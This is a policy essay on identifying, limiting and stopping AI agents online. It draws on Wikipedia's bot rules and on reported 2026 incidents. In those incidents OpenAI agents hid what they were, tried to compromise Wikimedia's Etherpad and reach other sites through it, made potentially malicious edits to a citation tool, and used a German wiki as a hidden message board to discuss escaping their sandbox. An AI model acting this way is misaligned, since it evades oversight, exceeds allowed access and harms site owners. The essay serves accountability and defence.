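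The template is invisible to readers. An editor adds it to a page, and any bot that supports it finds it in the page's source text and leaves the page alone. The editor can also allow particular bots by name. HagermanBot became the first bot to comply, on December 18, 2006. Another operator, AzaToth, soon published a 75-line function to check for the template, and programmers reduced it to four lines and translated it into five programming languages. Some toolkits for writing bots later included it by default. Wikipedia never required every bot to comply, but reviewers refused some requests for bots that did not, and they insisted that newsletter bots offer an opt-out.

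An ordinary editor can put the "nobots" template on a talk page to tell bots not to edit it, but the template can't stop a bot that ignores it. A website's robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers should stay away from, has the same limit. It covers fetching pages rather than editing them, and only the site's owner can change it.

Wikipedia can also enforce its template, because reviewers can require a bot to comply before they approve it, and an administrator can block a bot that breaks the terms of its approval. A site owner whose robots.txt is ignored has to identify and block the crawler without such help. A registry could make these requests easier to enforce by requiring agents to comply with them as a condition of entry. It would need a more detailed format than robots.txt, though, because a forum might welcome agents that read its discussions and refuse those that post.

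### Why Wikipedia can afford to act late

Wikipedia keeps the earlier versions of each page, with the account, time and summary for every change. If a bot damages an article, any editor can restore the previous version without the operator's help. Administrators can also block a bot on fairly weak evidence, because a bot blocked by mistake loses a few hours' work and can catch up later.

The public history also makes large repairs possible, because anyone can list the edits an account made while it was faulty. Geiger and Halfaker found a bot undoing a mass of unnecessary notices added by another bot, which an administrator had blocked. If a bot makes changes that readers can't see, editors should report the problem to the operator and leave the pages alone, because undoing the changes would only clutter the page histories again.

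A few kinds of harm are permanent even on Wikipedia. If a bot wrongly removes a newcomer's first contribution, the text can be restored in seconds, but the newcomer may never return. When TomWikiAssist posted its operator's name, deleting the message could not make people forget the name.

### Do approved bots fight?

Researchers have also used the same histories to study how often bots undo one another's work. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) covered 13 language editions over roughly Wikipedia's first ten years. The researchers started with 6,627 accounts that might be bots, checked their user pages and kept the 1,549 whose owners they could identify. They then compared digital fingerprints of each article's full text after every edit to find reverts, which are edits that return an article to an earlier version.

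On English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while people reverted other people an average of three times each. But bots make far more edits than people, and the comparison is very different when the researchers adjust for that.

| English Wikipedia, 2001–2010 | Bots reverting bots | People reverting people |
|---|---|---|
| Average reverts per account | 105 | 3 |
| Reverts per 1,000 edits | 2 | 79 |
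| Pairs in which each reverted the other | 46% | 9% |

Per edit, people reverted one another about 40 times as often as bots did. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledged that bots' higher totals didn't mean they fought more than people. They based their claim of conflict more on the pattern of the reverts, which went back and forth between the same two bots, typically about a month apart and sometimes for years. They thought this probably happened because bot owners had no formal way to coordinate. Most of the reverts involved bots that maintained links between language editions, and the researchers believed this conflict ended after Wikidata took over the links in 2013.

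The publicity left out much of this. The Oxford Internet Institute's 2017 press release, *Computer bots are more like humans than you might think*, described the 105 reverts as "three times the rate of human reverts". The paper's figure for people was three reverts per account, so the bots' figure was 35 times as high.

Geiger and Halfaker doubted that reverts between bots were usually conflicts. They collected 924,945 such reverts from seven language editions up to the end of 2016, about 562,000 of them in articles, and investigated examples to find out what the bots had been doing.

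In 2009, for example, an editor put spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot called Xqbot updated a page that redirected readers to the article. Months later, another editor removed the spaces, and a bot called DarknessBot updated the same page. DarknessBot's edit restored the earlier text exactly, so it counted as a revert of Xqbot's. But both bots were doing the same job with the same code, and any disagreement was between the editors who had renamed the article.

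Between March 5 and March 25, 2013, Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia, or about 7,300 a day, by removing redundant language links. The count alone could badly mislead someone into thinking that Addbot was destroying the work of dozens of other bots. Tsvetkova and colleagues' data end before this run, but their method would have treated all of these reverts as conflict.

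Each article once needed its own copy of these links. The English article on Japan, for instance, used to contain a hidden list of links to the articles on Japan in French, Japanese and other languages. Wikipedia's software read the list and displayed the links beside the article. Addbot checked whether Wikidata had an entry for each article, fetched the links stored there and removed only those links from the page. This destroyed nothing of value, because the software now took the links from Wikidata and still displayed them beside the article. Some of the 146,614 edits were probably on other kinds of page, since Geiger and Halfaker counted only 99,694 reverts between bots in English Wikipedia's articles in all of 2013.

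The researchers classified the remaining reverts by matching the bots' edit summaries against more than 60 patterns, and checked samples by hand. In English articles, 49% of the reverts involved links between language editions and 45% updated redirects after a page was renamed. Across the seven editions, they estimated that about 0.5% of reverts in articles, and at most 4%, were real conflicts.

Edit summaries can be wrong, because a faulty bot may describe what it was supposed to do rather than what it did. In July 2016, CyberBot II was meant to add archived copies of dead links, but a bug made it delete parts of references while its summaries listed those references as rescued. AnomieBOT kept repairing them. The two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times on one page in four days. The researchers' upper estimate is eight times their main one, so it still allows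 for many misleading summaries.

When editors reported the problem, CyberBot II's operator switched it off, fixed the bug and explained what had happened. Less obvious conflicts can last much longer. MathBot and FrescoBot changed the format of the same links back and forth for two and a half years before anyone noticed. The changes had no effect on what readers saw.

Wikipedia's editors had already found and settled every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined. This is good evidence that the remedies work on approved bots with known operators. It doesn't show how much of this success is due to the rules, because there is no comparable encyclopedia without them. Conventional bots also tend to repeat the same mistake in the same form, so their mistakes may be easier to recognise than an AI agent's.

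### Stopping an AI agent

A contact who must respond would be useful for AI agents too, as long as sites could act before getting a reply. Wikipedia's administrators can block a bot without waiting for its operator to respond. Other sites can also refuse an agent while they wait, but only on their own pages.

To stop an agent more widely, somebody would have to revoke its credentials. How quickly that worked would depend on how often sites checked the credentials. Wikipedia's software checks for a block whenever an account tries to edit, so a block takes effect immediately. With Web Bot Auth, an operator can withdraw a key by removing it from the published address, but a site with a saved copy may go on accepting it. If the site refreshes its copy once an hour, an agent making 100 requests a minute could make up to 6,000 more. Checking the address before accepting each request would prevent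 this, but it would slow every request and show whoever publishes the key which sites the agent visits. A reasonable compromise would be to check only before the agent buys or posts something.

Revoking a credential has no effect on an agent that never had one. Greig describes edits by OpenAI agents that had no bot approval, so Wikipedia had none to withdraw.

The operator can also stop the agent by cutting off its model. Suppose a company has a central switch that does this within 35 seconds of a halt order. At Wikipedia's normal speed limit, a bot would make about 12 edits in that time, which an editor could quickly undo. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, and noticing the problem can take far longer. A website's owner probably couldn't give the order. A registry could require operators to have such a switch and to say how quickly they would act on an outside request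 to use it.

It would be risky to give AI agents a stop button that anyone can press, like the one many Wikipedia bots have. A shop could stop a rival's agent on the busiest day of the year, or a stranger could interrupt an agent that had booked someone's flight but not the hotel. It seems better to let each site order an agent off its own pages and let only the operator stop it everywhere. Both orders should act on the harness, the software that runs the model, since the model might not follow an instruction to stop.

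### Acts that nobody can undo

Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. A bank can sometimes recover a mistaken payment, but a cryptocurrency transfer usually can't be reversed unless the recipient agrees. The sender can apologise for a message, but the recipient may already have acted on it. The owner of a password leaked by an agent can change it, but a patient can't make a leaked medical record private again, and nobody may know how many copies exist.

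For repeated acts such as payments, the possible loss depends on the size of each payment, how often the agent makes one and how long it takes somebody to stop it. If a faulty agent makes ten €200 payments an hour while its operator sleeps for 12 hours, it will spend €24,000. Cutting the time a halt takes from ten minutes to 35 seconds would hardly change that total, because the agent would have spent nearly all the money before anybody ordered it to stop. A spending limit of €500 a day would have stopped it after two payments.

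A delay can give the user time to cancel an agent's action. A bank might hold an agent's payments for an hour, or an email service might wait ten minutes before sending the agent's messages. A delay wouldn't suit an agent trying to buy the last seat on a train. There, the user could approve the price in advance and rely on the spending limit to limit the loss from any mistake.

Backups similarly limit the damage from deletion. A company that keeps a recent copy of its database where the agent can't reach it may lose only a few hours of work if the live database is deleted. An operator who wants to let an agent delete records should therefore have to show that somebody has tested restoring them from a backup.

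Limits and delays give much less protection against leaks, because one short message can contain a thousand passwords and look harmless to whoever checks it. The safest course is to bar agents that can read confidential records from sending anything outside the organisation. That rules out some useful work, such as answering patients' questions by email, unless a person reads each reply before it goes out.

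## Agents that hide what they are or who runs them

Wikipedia's remedies work best when editors can reach a bot's operator and the operator wants to keep running the bot. An agent can escape these remedies by posing as a person, or by disclosing that it is software but not who runs it. Wikipedia forbids bots from posing as people but has never required operators to give their legal names.

### Pseudonyms and anonymity

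A pseudonym is a lasting name that carries a record of conduct without revealing a legal identity. Primefac reviews other people's bots and runs one under that name. An editor with a complaint about the bot doesn't need to know Primefac's legal name. The account has a long record, a place in the Bot Approvals Group and the trust of other editors, and Primefac could lose all of these by running a bot badly.

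An anonymous operator has no lasting name, and so no track record to lose. People who edit Wikipedia without registering are close to this position. Since November 2025, according to The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, they have been given temporary accounts. The software generates a name for each unregistered editor and stores it in a cookie for up to 90 days. Anyone who clears the cookie gets a new name, so a blocked editor loses at most three months of history. Bsoyka, by contrast, took more than a year to go from a first refusal to a first approval for a bot.

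The risk of losing a pseudonymous account deters an operator from misusing a bot only if the account is worth more to them than what they could gain. On Wikipedia it usually is, because there is little to steal. But somebody who stood to make €50,000 from one fraudulent transfer would readily give up a well-regarded account. A registry could therefore accept pseudonyms for operators of agents that only post and edit, but it would need the legal name of anyone operating an agent that can move large sums.

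### The rule against exposing identities

Wikipedia's harassment policy forbids posting another editor's personal information, such as a legal name or employer, unless that person has already disclosed it on Wikipedia. The rule applies whether or not the information is correct. Other editors should neither confirm nor deny it, and an administrator may immediately block whoever posted it.

Wikipedia's rule against exposing editors' identities protects people who could lose a job, or suffer worse, because of their editing. The rule also covers people who run bots, so editors may ask which account is responsible for a bot, but they may not track down the person behind that account and publish the name.

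The rule doesn't clearly cover an agent that names its own operator, as TomWikiAssist did. Since a bot's account counts as its operator's, the operator has arguably disclosed their own name, which is allowed. But if nobody told the agent to give the name, it has exposed a person who may have wanted to stay private. If it made the name up, it has exposed a stranger who has never run a bot. These cases would look the same on a talk page, and editors could tell them apart only by researching a private person, which the rule is meant to prevent.

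The safest response is probably to hide the message until the person named confirms it. This does little harm if the name turns out to be right. The confirmation has to come from something the person controls, such as an established account or a company's website.

A company can give the same kind of confirmation. Outsiders believed that OpenAI ran the agents using a disused German wiki as a message board. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company said on September 5, 2026, that its agents had used wiki sites in this way, which is much better evidence. A registry should likewise list an operator only after the operator, not the agent, confirms the entry.

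### HermeneuticMind

In March 2026, editors suspected that the account HermeneuticMind was an agent. Unlike TomWikiAssist, it never said it was one, so their only evidence was its edits, which a person could have made.

Administrators can act against an account suspected of being an agent without deciding whether a person or an agent runs it. They can apply the rule on bot-like editing, or act because the account keeps making bad edits after several warnings, which can get a person blocked too. A soft block would let a wrongly suspected person open another account, but it would also let an agent's operator do so.

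An operator who read about both cases might conclude that it is better not to disclose an agent, since TomWikiAssist's openness got it blocked quickly. Wikipedia could weaken that incentive by inviting operators who disclose their agents to apply for approval, and by keeping its longest blocks for accounts that conceal what they are.

### The Wikimedia Foundation's investigation

In autumn 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation investigated agents that had not identified themselves to its editors. News reports had described OpenAI's agents trying to break into other websites, and the foundation wanted to know whether they had been on Wikimedia sites too. Selena Deckelmann, its chief product and technology officer, published the findings on October 5. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes them at length.

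The foundation published a list of the agents' edits. Nobody had sought bot approval for these edits, and none appeared on pages that general readers see. Almost all were sandbox tests, and a few changed the citation tool's settings.

Agents had also tried to compromise Etherpad, the foundation's note-taking tool, and to reach other websites through it, but failed. Other agents kept notes on their tasks there, but the notes didn't appear to lead to coordination. The investigators found no evidence that the agents had compromised Wikimedia's systems or data.

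The agents read far more than they edited. They made millions of requests, including hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which researchers and developers use to search Wikidata's facts.

That traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of the query service, which began on May 7 and lasted almost 95 hours. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) summarises the engineers' review of the outage. At the worst point, half of all outside requests timed out. Six servers kept returning data more than 20 hours old.

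The engineers needed four days to find a scraper that was overloading the service. They had based their first rate limits on a sample of one request in every 128, which missed the scraper. A program that sent 1,000 requests an hour would appear only about eight times in an hour's sample, and if it used many network addresses, no single address would stand out. Someone found the scraper by reading the logs manually. The engineers later lifted the limits, which had caught legitimate users.

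In their review, the engineers blamed "aggressive web scrapers" and named no company. The foundation has not said whether the scraper that the sample missed belonged to OpenAI.

### How sure the foundation was

The foundation based its attribution on its own investigation and on research by a group called Ruby Hack and two non-profits that study AI systems, METR and Transluce. It worded some findings more confidently than others.

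| Finding | The foundation's wording |
|---|---|
| Some of OpenAI's agents had been active on Wikimedia's platforms | It could "confirm" this |
| OpenAI operated the agents that made the edits | It "believe[s]" this |
| OpenAI operated the agents that kept notes on their tasks | "likely" |
| Some edits were meant to misuse the citation tool | "potentially malicious" |
| The agents' traffic helped to cause the outage in May | "may have contributed" |

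Other people can examine the published edits, but the purpose of the edits to the citation tool is harder to establish. The evidence linking OpenAI to the outage is weaker still, because other scrapers alone could have caused it.

The names given in requests would have been poor evidence of who sent them. *The "bigg" bosses* (Kolbe, Bri and HaeB, 2025) quotes Giuseppe Lavagetto, an engineer at the Wikimedia Foundation, on what he calls an "impersonators problem". Most of the traffic that claimed to come from the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta came from unrelated cloud providers.

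Tracing edits by network address was once easier. In 2007 the website WikiScanner let anyone match unregistered edits to the organisations whose networks they came from. This worked because people edited from their employers' networks and Wikipedia published their addresses. The address of an agent on a rented server would identify only the cloud provider, and temporary accounts now hide unregistered editors' addresses from the public.

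*Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Deckelmann was troubled by how much work it took to examine what the agents had done and trace it to an operator. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents. Volunteers did some of the work too, and *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) describes how they kept finding new sites where rogue agents had gathered. If the agents had carried verifiable identifiers, site owners could have learned in minutes whose they were.

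### What the foundation asked for and how OpenAI replied

The foundation asked AI companies, at a minimum, to make their systems easy for non-profit website owners to identify and to let those owners choose how the systems interact with their services. It also wanted OpenAI to acknowledge that it was responsible for monitoring its agents and preventing such risks. Deckelmann argued that AI companies were leaving the burden to everyone else, including smaller organisations. Jamie Beckland of APIContext, which monitors the interfaces programs use, told Muncaster that the findings pointed to a serious failure of safety controls. But he thought every organisation with a public service now had to be able to recognise and block agents that misbehave, which few small websites can afford.

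OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company appreciated the "detailed findings" and was working with the foundation to analyse the activity, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). Two days after the findings came out, OpenAI said its continuing investigation had not established that the company had affected Wikimedia's service in May (RIA Novosti's *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов са сбоем в Wikimedia* (2026)), but it did not dispute the edits in either statement.

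The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less apologetic about agents in general. On the day of the foundation's announcement, he told Politico that people should accept some harm in return for what AI can offer, Greig reports.

By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of what it called "misaligned agent activity", according to Novaknown. The foundation says it found the activity through its own investigation and has not said whether it received a notice. A registry could require operators to send such notices promptly, but that would help only if operators knew where their agents had been.

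### Does registration bind only the willing?

People who run agents for fraud or spam have no reason to register them, so a registry might burden honest operators while missing the most harmful ones.

Wikipedia's experience with paid editing gives this objection some support. In 2013 an investigation into Wiki-PR, a company that edited Wikipedia for paying clients, ended with more than 250 accounts blocked or banned. The Wikimedia Foundation then changed its terms of use to require paid editors to disclose whom they worked for. Another firm run by Wiki-PR's founders still kept editing its clients' articles, according to former employees.

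The disclosure rule still had some value, because it made concealment an offence in itself. An editor who uncovers an undisclosed paid account doesn't have to prove that its articles are biased. Similarly, a site that required agents to register could remove an unregistered one without waiting for it to cause damage, as Wikipedia does with unapproved bots.

The objection also assumes that the harm comes from operators who would refuse to register. OpenAI already signs ChatGPT Agent's requests and would probably be among the first to join a registry. But its other agents edited Wikipedia without disclosing what they were. A duty to label every agent would bind a company like this, which could comply by having its network sign each outgoing request.

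Even that would fail if an agent sent its requests through somebody else's tool. If the agents had succeeded in using Wikimedia's citation tool as a relay, the sites receiving the requests would have seen traffic from Wikimedia and might have blamed the foundation for it.

### Admitting only registered agents

A site doesn't have to find every unregistered agent if it blocks them from actions that could do serious damage. A bank could accept payment orders only from its customers and from registered agents acting for them. Wikipedia could let only experienced editors and approved bots change the settings of its citation tool. Few other people need to change those settings, so the restriction would cause little inconvenience, and it would probably have stopped the agents' potentially malicious edits.

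An agent could still pose as the bank's customer. The bank would then need a step that is hard for software to complete alone, such as a confirmation on the customer's phone. Most people would put up with this for a €5,000 transfer, but not to read an article.

Wikipedia also wants strangers to read its pages and try out edits, which is most of what OpenAI's agents did. Restricting access answers the objection well for a few sensitive actions, but it can do little about heavy traffic to pages open to everyone.

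### Checks by model and computing providers

An agent needs a model and a computer, and many operators rent both. The companies that supply them could help to trace an agent that carries no label:

1. The provider checks who a customer is before giving access. A working payment card might be enough for a small account, while a large one might require company documents.
2. The provider logs which customer's agent produced each output, and when.
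3. A site with a complaint sends the provider the text and time of the act.
4. The provider searches its logs, and can then warn the customer, suspend the account or give the name to a court.

The site would need the customer's name only if the case went to court. Since TomWikiAssist ran on Claude, Anthropic could perhaps have found the customer account responsible from the text of one edit. A site that didn't know which model an agent used would have to ask several companies, but there are far fewer large model providers than operators.

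Searching logs for one known edit at a known minute should be much cheaper than OpenAI's review, which cost more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI was looking through an enormous set of records for misconduct that nobody had yet described. The foundation's published list of edits makes the narrower search possible.

Open-weight models are a bigger problem because anyone can download one and run it without the developer seeing what it writes. If the operator runs it on a rented server, the computing provider knows who is paying but may have no record of the model's output. If the operator runs it at home, the internet provider may be the only company to ask. Strict checks would also give people with something to hide a reason to switch to these models.

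Even a complete log may identify the wrong person. A criminal who steals a company's access key can run an agent on that company's account, and the provider's records will identify the company as the customer running it. Providers should treat a match between an agent and an account as a reason to contact the customer, not as proof of who gave the order.

### Fewer suspects, and more of them people

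Registration could also help investigators rule out the agents that identify themselves. Suppose 1,000 agents post on a forum, and 900 are registered and labelled. If an unlabelled agent posts spam, the moderators need to consider only the other 100.

That tenfold improvement holds only if the moderators already know an agent was responsible. If they don't, and 50,000 people also use the forum, registration reduces the number of possible culprits from 51,000 to 50,100, or by less than 2%. The moderators also can't completely rule out the registered operators, because one of their agents may have acted without its label.

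Detection software would help, but it would also flag many people wrongly. If it detected 95% of the 100 unlabelled agents and wrongly flagged 1% of the people, it would flag 95 agents and 500 people, so about five in every six flagged accounts would belong to people. That proportion would rise as more operators registered their agents, because fewer unlabelled agents would remain.

Wikimedia's engineers have blocked people by mistake. Kolbe and colleagues describe a longtime Wikipedia editor who reported broken images and map links, which were caused by a filter against a disruptive AI crawler. Lavagetto apologised, but said the filter had been the only way to keep images working for much of Asia and the Americas. In January 2026, an engineer hurriedly blocked traffic to restore the Wikidata Query Service, and the block shut out someone whose program made two requests an hour.

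Those users temporarily lost some images and data. An editor publicly accused of being an AI may lose other editors' trust and has no easy way to disprove the accusation. Sites should therefore respond to mere suspicion with measures they can reverse, such as a lower rate limit or a private question.

### The cost to privacy and anonymous speech

Governments may want to see any list of who runs which agent. In August 2025, the US House Oversight Committee (2025) asked the Wikimedia Foundation for records on editors whom Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, its highest panel for disputes, had acted against. The House committee wanted identifying details such as names, network addresses and activity logs. Wikipedia doesn't normally ask editors for their legal names, so the foundation should have few to hand over.

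Being identified can be far more dangerous than facing a congressional inquiry. Saudi Arabia arrested two contributors to the Arabic Wikipedia in 2020, and courts sentenced them to 32 and 8 years in prison. Someone in a similar position might want an agent to save copies of government pages before officials delete them. If every agent had to be registered under a legal name, that person would have to put their name on a list that the government might obtain.

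At present, people who want to stay anonymous can do without an agent, but that will become harder if agents become the usual way to search, post and deal with companies. A rule that every agent must have a named operator would then come close to requiring everyone to identify themselves online.

Pseudonymous entries would avoid much of this for low-risk agents, especially if the registry gave new names low limits so that operators had something to lose. Where the registry required a legal name, a trusted intermediary could hold it, though a court could still order the intermediary to disclose it and a hacker could steal it.

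Providers' logs could be more intrusive than the registry. A registry entry might show that someone runs a shopping agent, while a log could show everything the person bought. Deleting logs after 90 days would protect customers, but it would have destroyed the records of May's traffic well before the foundation published its findings in October.

As a compromise, the provider could delete the readable text of an agent's messages to outside sites sooner, but keep a fingerprint of each message, computed with a secret key, alongside the customer's account number. Given the exact wording of an edit, the provider could compute its fingerprint with the same key and look for a match. This wouldn't work if the site had altered the text, and it couldn't identify who sent a flood of identical page requests, because thousands of customers might have sent the same ones.

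## Many copies of one agent

A site that knows who operates an agent still has to decide how many agents it is dealing with, because the operator can run one copy or ten thousand. Wikipedia's rules work best when the number of copies is small.

### Limits that apply to one account

Most of Wikipedia's controls on bots, including the speed limit and blocks, apply to accounts. The bot policy lets an operator open a separate account for each task, but the need for approval limits the number of accounts.

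A bot that edits all day at the usual limit of twenty edits a minute makes 28,800 edits (20 × 60 × 24). If somebody runs 1,000 copies of an AI agent, each with its own account and each making two edits an hour, together they make 48,000 edits a day. That is two-thirds more than the bot makes, although each copy edits at one six-hundredth of the limit.

Blocking one copy would reduce the total by 48 edits a day. Administrators would have to find and block 400 copies to reduce the total to that of a single bot editing at the ceiling, and the operator could start 400 more.

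Administrators could apply the rule on bot-like editing to the copies if they treated them as one editor, because 48,000 edits a day is large-scale. But someone would first have to show that the accounts were connected, which would be hard because each makes only two edits an hour, as a keen volunteer might.

### One party posing as many

Computer scientists call one party's use of many identities the Sybil problem, after a 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. It arises when a system gives every identity a share of something, such as a vote or an allowance of requests, and identities are easy to create. One party can then take many shares, return under a new name after a block, or make one opinion look like a consensus. Fewer than fifty editors voted on Wikipedia's guideline on language models in March 2026, so an operator with fifty convincing accounts could have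 outnumbered them.

Wikipedia's editors let people have more than one account for honest reasons, such as running a bot, but forbid using several accounts to fake support, avoid scrutiny or get around a block. They call a deceptive extra account a sockpuppet. The rule against sockpuppets applies to the person behind the accounts, unlike the speed limit, which applies to a bot. A few trusted editors can compare technical data, such as network addresses, to see whether suspicious accounts share an owner.

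That rule is easier to enforce against people than against agents. A person with twenty accounts writes everything posted under them, and tends to repeat the same phrases and keep the same hours. Copies of an agent may also write alike, but so may thousands of unrelated agents that run on the same model. An editor who matched accounts by style might link TomWikiAssist to strangers who also used Claude.

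A new identity is also much easier to create. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) estimates that starting another copy of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a company. The paper gives no calculation for this figure, but the gap is obviously large. It also points out that even operators with no bad intentions have a reason to make their agents hard to trace, because they risk liability for what the agents do.

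### When is it still the same agent?

Before a site can count copies together, it needs some idea of what makes two of them the same agent. *The Pando Problem* compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of genetically identical aspens that share a root system. Someone could count each trunk as an individual or the whole grove as one. A cutting planted elsewhere would have the same genes but no connection to the roots. The best way to count depends on why somebody is counting.

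Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed an answer when most people still used AI through chat windows. Their identifier has one part for the AI system and another for the instance, which is roughly one user's chat session. They suggested what should happen when either changes:

- If the system switches to a different model, the system's part of the identifier changes.
- If a user trains the system further on new data, it gets a new system identifier with a link to the old one.
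- If a user reloads a saved session, the instance keeps its identifier, because its past may help to explain what it does next.
- If a session splits into two branches, each branch gets a new identifier with a link to the original.
- If somebody combines several instances, the combination gets a new identifier with links to its parts.

These suggestions keep an agent's history available when its identifier changes. They leave open whether a block or an approval should carry over to the new identifier, which matters more for an agent that runs for months.

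If an update requires a new trial, the old approval should lapse until the agent passes. A block should stay in force through any update, or an operator could escape it by editing a sentence of the instructions. Deleting the agent's memory shouldn't lift a block either, since a fresh copy with the same instructions may well repeat the mistake.

If an agent is transferred to a new operator, its good reputation shouldn't pass with it automatically. Otherwise a fraudster could buy an agent that had behaved well for a year and exploit its high limits. The old operator should still be responsible for any damage from before the transfer.

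Arbel and colleagues want the law to identify agents by their goals as well. "Thin" identity, in their terms, links each act to a human, while "thick" identity picks out a lasting agent with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize the agent that misbehaved. They argue that penalties for humans won't be enough, because operators can't foresee or watch everything their agents do. Even if they are right, a website can limit an agent's edits without knowing its goals, as long as it can link the agent to its operator and tell one copy from another.

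### What each identifier is good for

An identifier can refer to the model, the agent, the instance or the operator. For TomWikiAssist, the model was Claude, the agent was Claude combined with OpenClaw and its instructions, an instance was one running copy, and the operator was Bryan Jacobs.

| Identifier | What others can block | What others can trace | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Every agent that uses the model | The model's developer | A block hits thousands of unrelated operators |
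| Agent | Every copy of one agent | Its stated task and past conduct | The operator can rename the agent |
| Instance | One running copy | What that copy did | The operator can start another copy |
| Operator | Everything the operator runs | Whoever has to answer for the agent | A block may stop many harmless agents |

Suppose one of 1,000 copies of an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and begins posting spam. If each copy has an instance identifier, a site can block that copy and leave the other 999 working. But if the fault is in the instructions that all the copies share, the site needs to block the whole agent instead of blocking copies one by one. If the operator then renames the agent, only a block on the operator will work. A model identifier is useful mainly when a new version causes trouble for many operators at once and somebody has to tell the developer.

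Existing systems cover these levels poorly. Chan, Kolt and colleagues note that website access tokens usually identify a user or a device, and only on the site that issued them. Revoking one doesn't stop the agent from going to another site. In the later *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues add that a network address may not reliably identify an instance. For example, copies can share a server or move between servers.

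If ten forums saw the same identifier on a malfunctioning instance, each could report it to the deployer. The deployer would see ten complaints about one copy instead of ten apparently separate problems, and could shut it down. This works only if the deployer responds, as *IDs for AI Systems* acknowledges. The paper recommends only limited trials, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people, and argues that services should still admit agents without identifiers.

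### Agents that start other agents

An agent may create the extra copies itself. It can divide a task into parts and give each part to a sub-agent, which works under its direction and often disappears afterwards. Arbel and colleagues cite the developer of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, as saying that the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents. Srinivasan (2026) observes that other companies often build the specialised agents that a primary agent calls on, and argues that proposed liability rules still assume a single agent.

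Blycha and colleagues distinguish temporary sub-agents from copies that persist and take on their own work. An agent can currently create either kind without registering it or recording the legal authority under which it acts. An operator may therefore not know how many agents are running, and so be unable to report the number to a registry.

Deleted sub-agents can make an investigation very difficult. Arbel and colleagues imagine someone who lets an AI assistant improve their home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' agents and some small open-source ones. Three months later the FBI calls because one of these agents connected the house to a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy that approved the connection.

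Linked identifiers are meant for such cases. In one example from Chan, Kolt and colleagues, a user tells an agent to carry out a phone scam, and the agent starts sub-agents through several deployers. The telephone company requires an identifier before it connects a call and stores it in the call record. Police can then follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues think this would mostly save time, because police might also trace the calls through network addresses. The links would matter more if the agents had used rented servers in several countries.

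Registering every sub-agent centrally would be wasteful. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a framework for managing the identities of AI systems, calls for each agent to have a unique, persistent identifier and a genuinely accountable human owner. If one operator ran 1,000 copies of an agent and each copy started 20 sub-agents a day, the operator would need 7.3 million new identifiers a year. The registry could instead list the operator and the agent, while the operator kept records of instances and sub-agents. The operator would have to keep these records long enough after the sub-agents stopped running for somebody to notice harm and complain.

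### The DseWiki episode

OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, as a message board in 2026. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Willison (2026) gives the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The agents began posting links there on May 24, and a moderator noticed and cleaned up on June 2. About 13,000 edits followed in the week from June 16. Activity stopped on June 22, apart from a last burst on July 1 and 2.

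The best estimate for DseWiki is about 17,000 edits, though reports differ. The outside researchers who found the activity counted roughly 17,000 there and 18,000 across all the sites they examined, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Seetharaman and Satter (2026) reported more than 15,000 edits in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) attributed all 18,000 to DseWiki, apparently by mistake.

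The number of agents is less certain. They posted under more than 3,700 names, but they chose the names themselves, so one agent could have used several names, or several agents could have shared one. The names averaged fewer than five edits each. Blocking them one at a time would have achieved little, because many were probably no longer in use by the time anyone noticed them.

A speed limit wouldn't have helped much either. Even in the busiest week, all the names together averaged about 1.3 edits a minute, far below Wikipedia's limit for a single bot. That rate would have added only about 1% to the 118 or so edits a minute that English Wikipedia received in 2025, but it overwhelmed a wiki used to two edits a year. A combined limit for an operator's agents has to suit the site they are visiting.

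The researchers, who included Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, found the posts in late August. They had three main reasons to suspect OpenAI:

- About half of the names suggested a connection to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26".
- About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses.
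- Visitors from OpenAI's own network first appeared on June 21, browsing as people would, and the editing stopped the next day.

The names and the use of Azure were weak evidence, because anyone can call an agent "OpenAIResearcher" and Azure has many other customers. The visits from OpenAI's network were much stronger evidence, because an impostor couldn't easily browse from there. The timing also suggested that the visitors could stop the agents.

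Reuters reported OpenAI's confirmation on September 5, one day after the researchers published and 11 weeks after the first visits from the company's network. On September 7, the European Commission said it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki but wouldn't say when (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

Volunteers then searched other sites for the same odd names and phrases and found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites. Axios reported that they couldn't link the activity on most of the newly found sites to any company. One of these sites was a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, where agents made close to 30 edits between May and July (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). The teacher could not have recognised from 30 edits that thousands of agents were active.

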